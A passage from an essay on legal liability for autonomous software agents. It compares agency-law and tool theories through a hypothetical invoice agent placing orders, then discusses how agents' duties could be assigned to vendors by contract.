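In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that courts should treat some programs as legal agents. They object that treating programs as mere tools can make users liable for everything a program does, however unexpected. Under agency law's rules on authority, a court could ask what the user had allowed and what the other party could reasonably believe. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) argue that giving machines legal personality would help people escape responsibility by letting a company shift its liabilities onto a machine that has no money. This objection applies only in part to Chopra and White's proposal, which doesn't depend on full legal personality.

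The firm probably has to pay for Harrow's $1,240 order under either theory. Under agency law, it pays because Harrow had no notice, and under the tool theory, because the order came from software the firm had left logged in. The theories differ more when the software does something nobody expected. If the agent misreads a message and orders $1,900 of the wrong paper, the firm would likely still pay under the tool theory. Under agency law, it has an argument against paying if Harrow had reason to know the agent could order only the usual kind.

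The rules on notice and apparent authority apply fairly well to software, since they depend on what the principal did and what the outsider believed, but the agent's duties don't. A human agent must be loyal, notice when circumstances have changed and pay for losses caused by exceeding the authority, and a court can't enforce any of these duties against a program. Wu would apply them to the company behind the software, which can exceed the authority a user gives it and can be sued. This doesn't help when the firm runs the software itself, because no other company is acting for it. If a vendor runs the invoice agent, the firm can write the duties into their contract by requiring the vendor to use the mailbox and logins only to process invoices, stop when the firm gives notice, and cover any loss from a payment or order outside the written limits.
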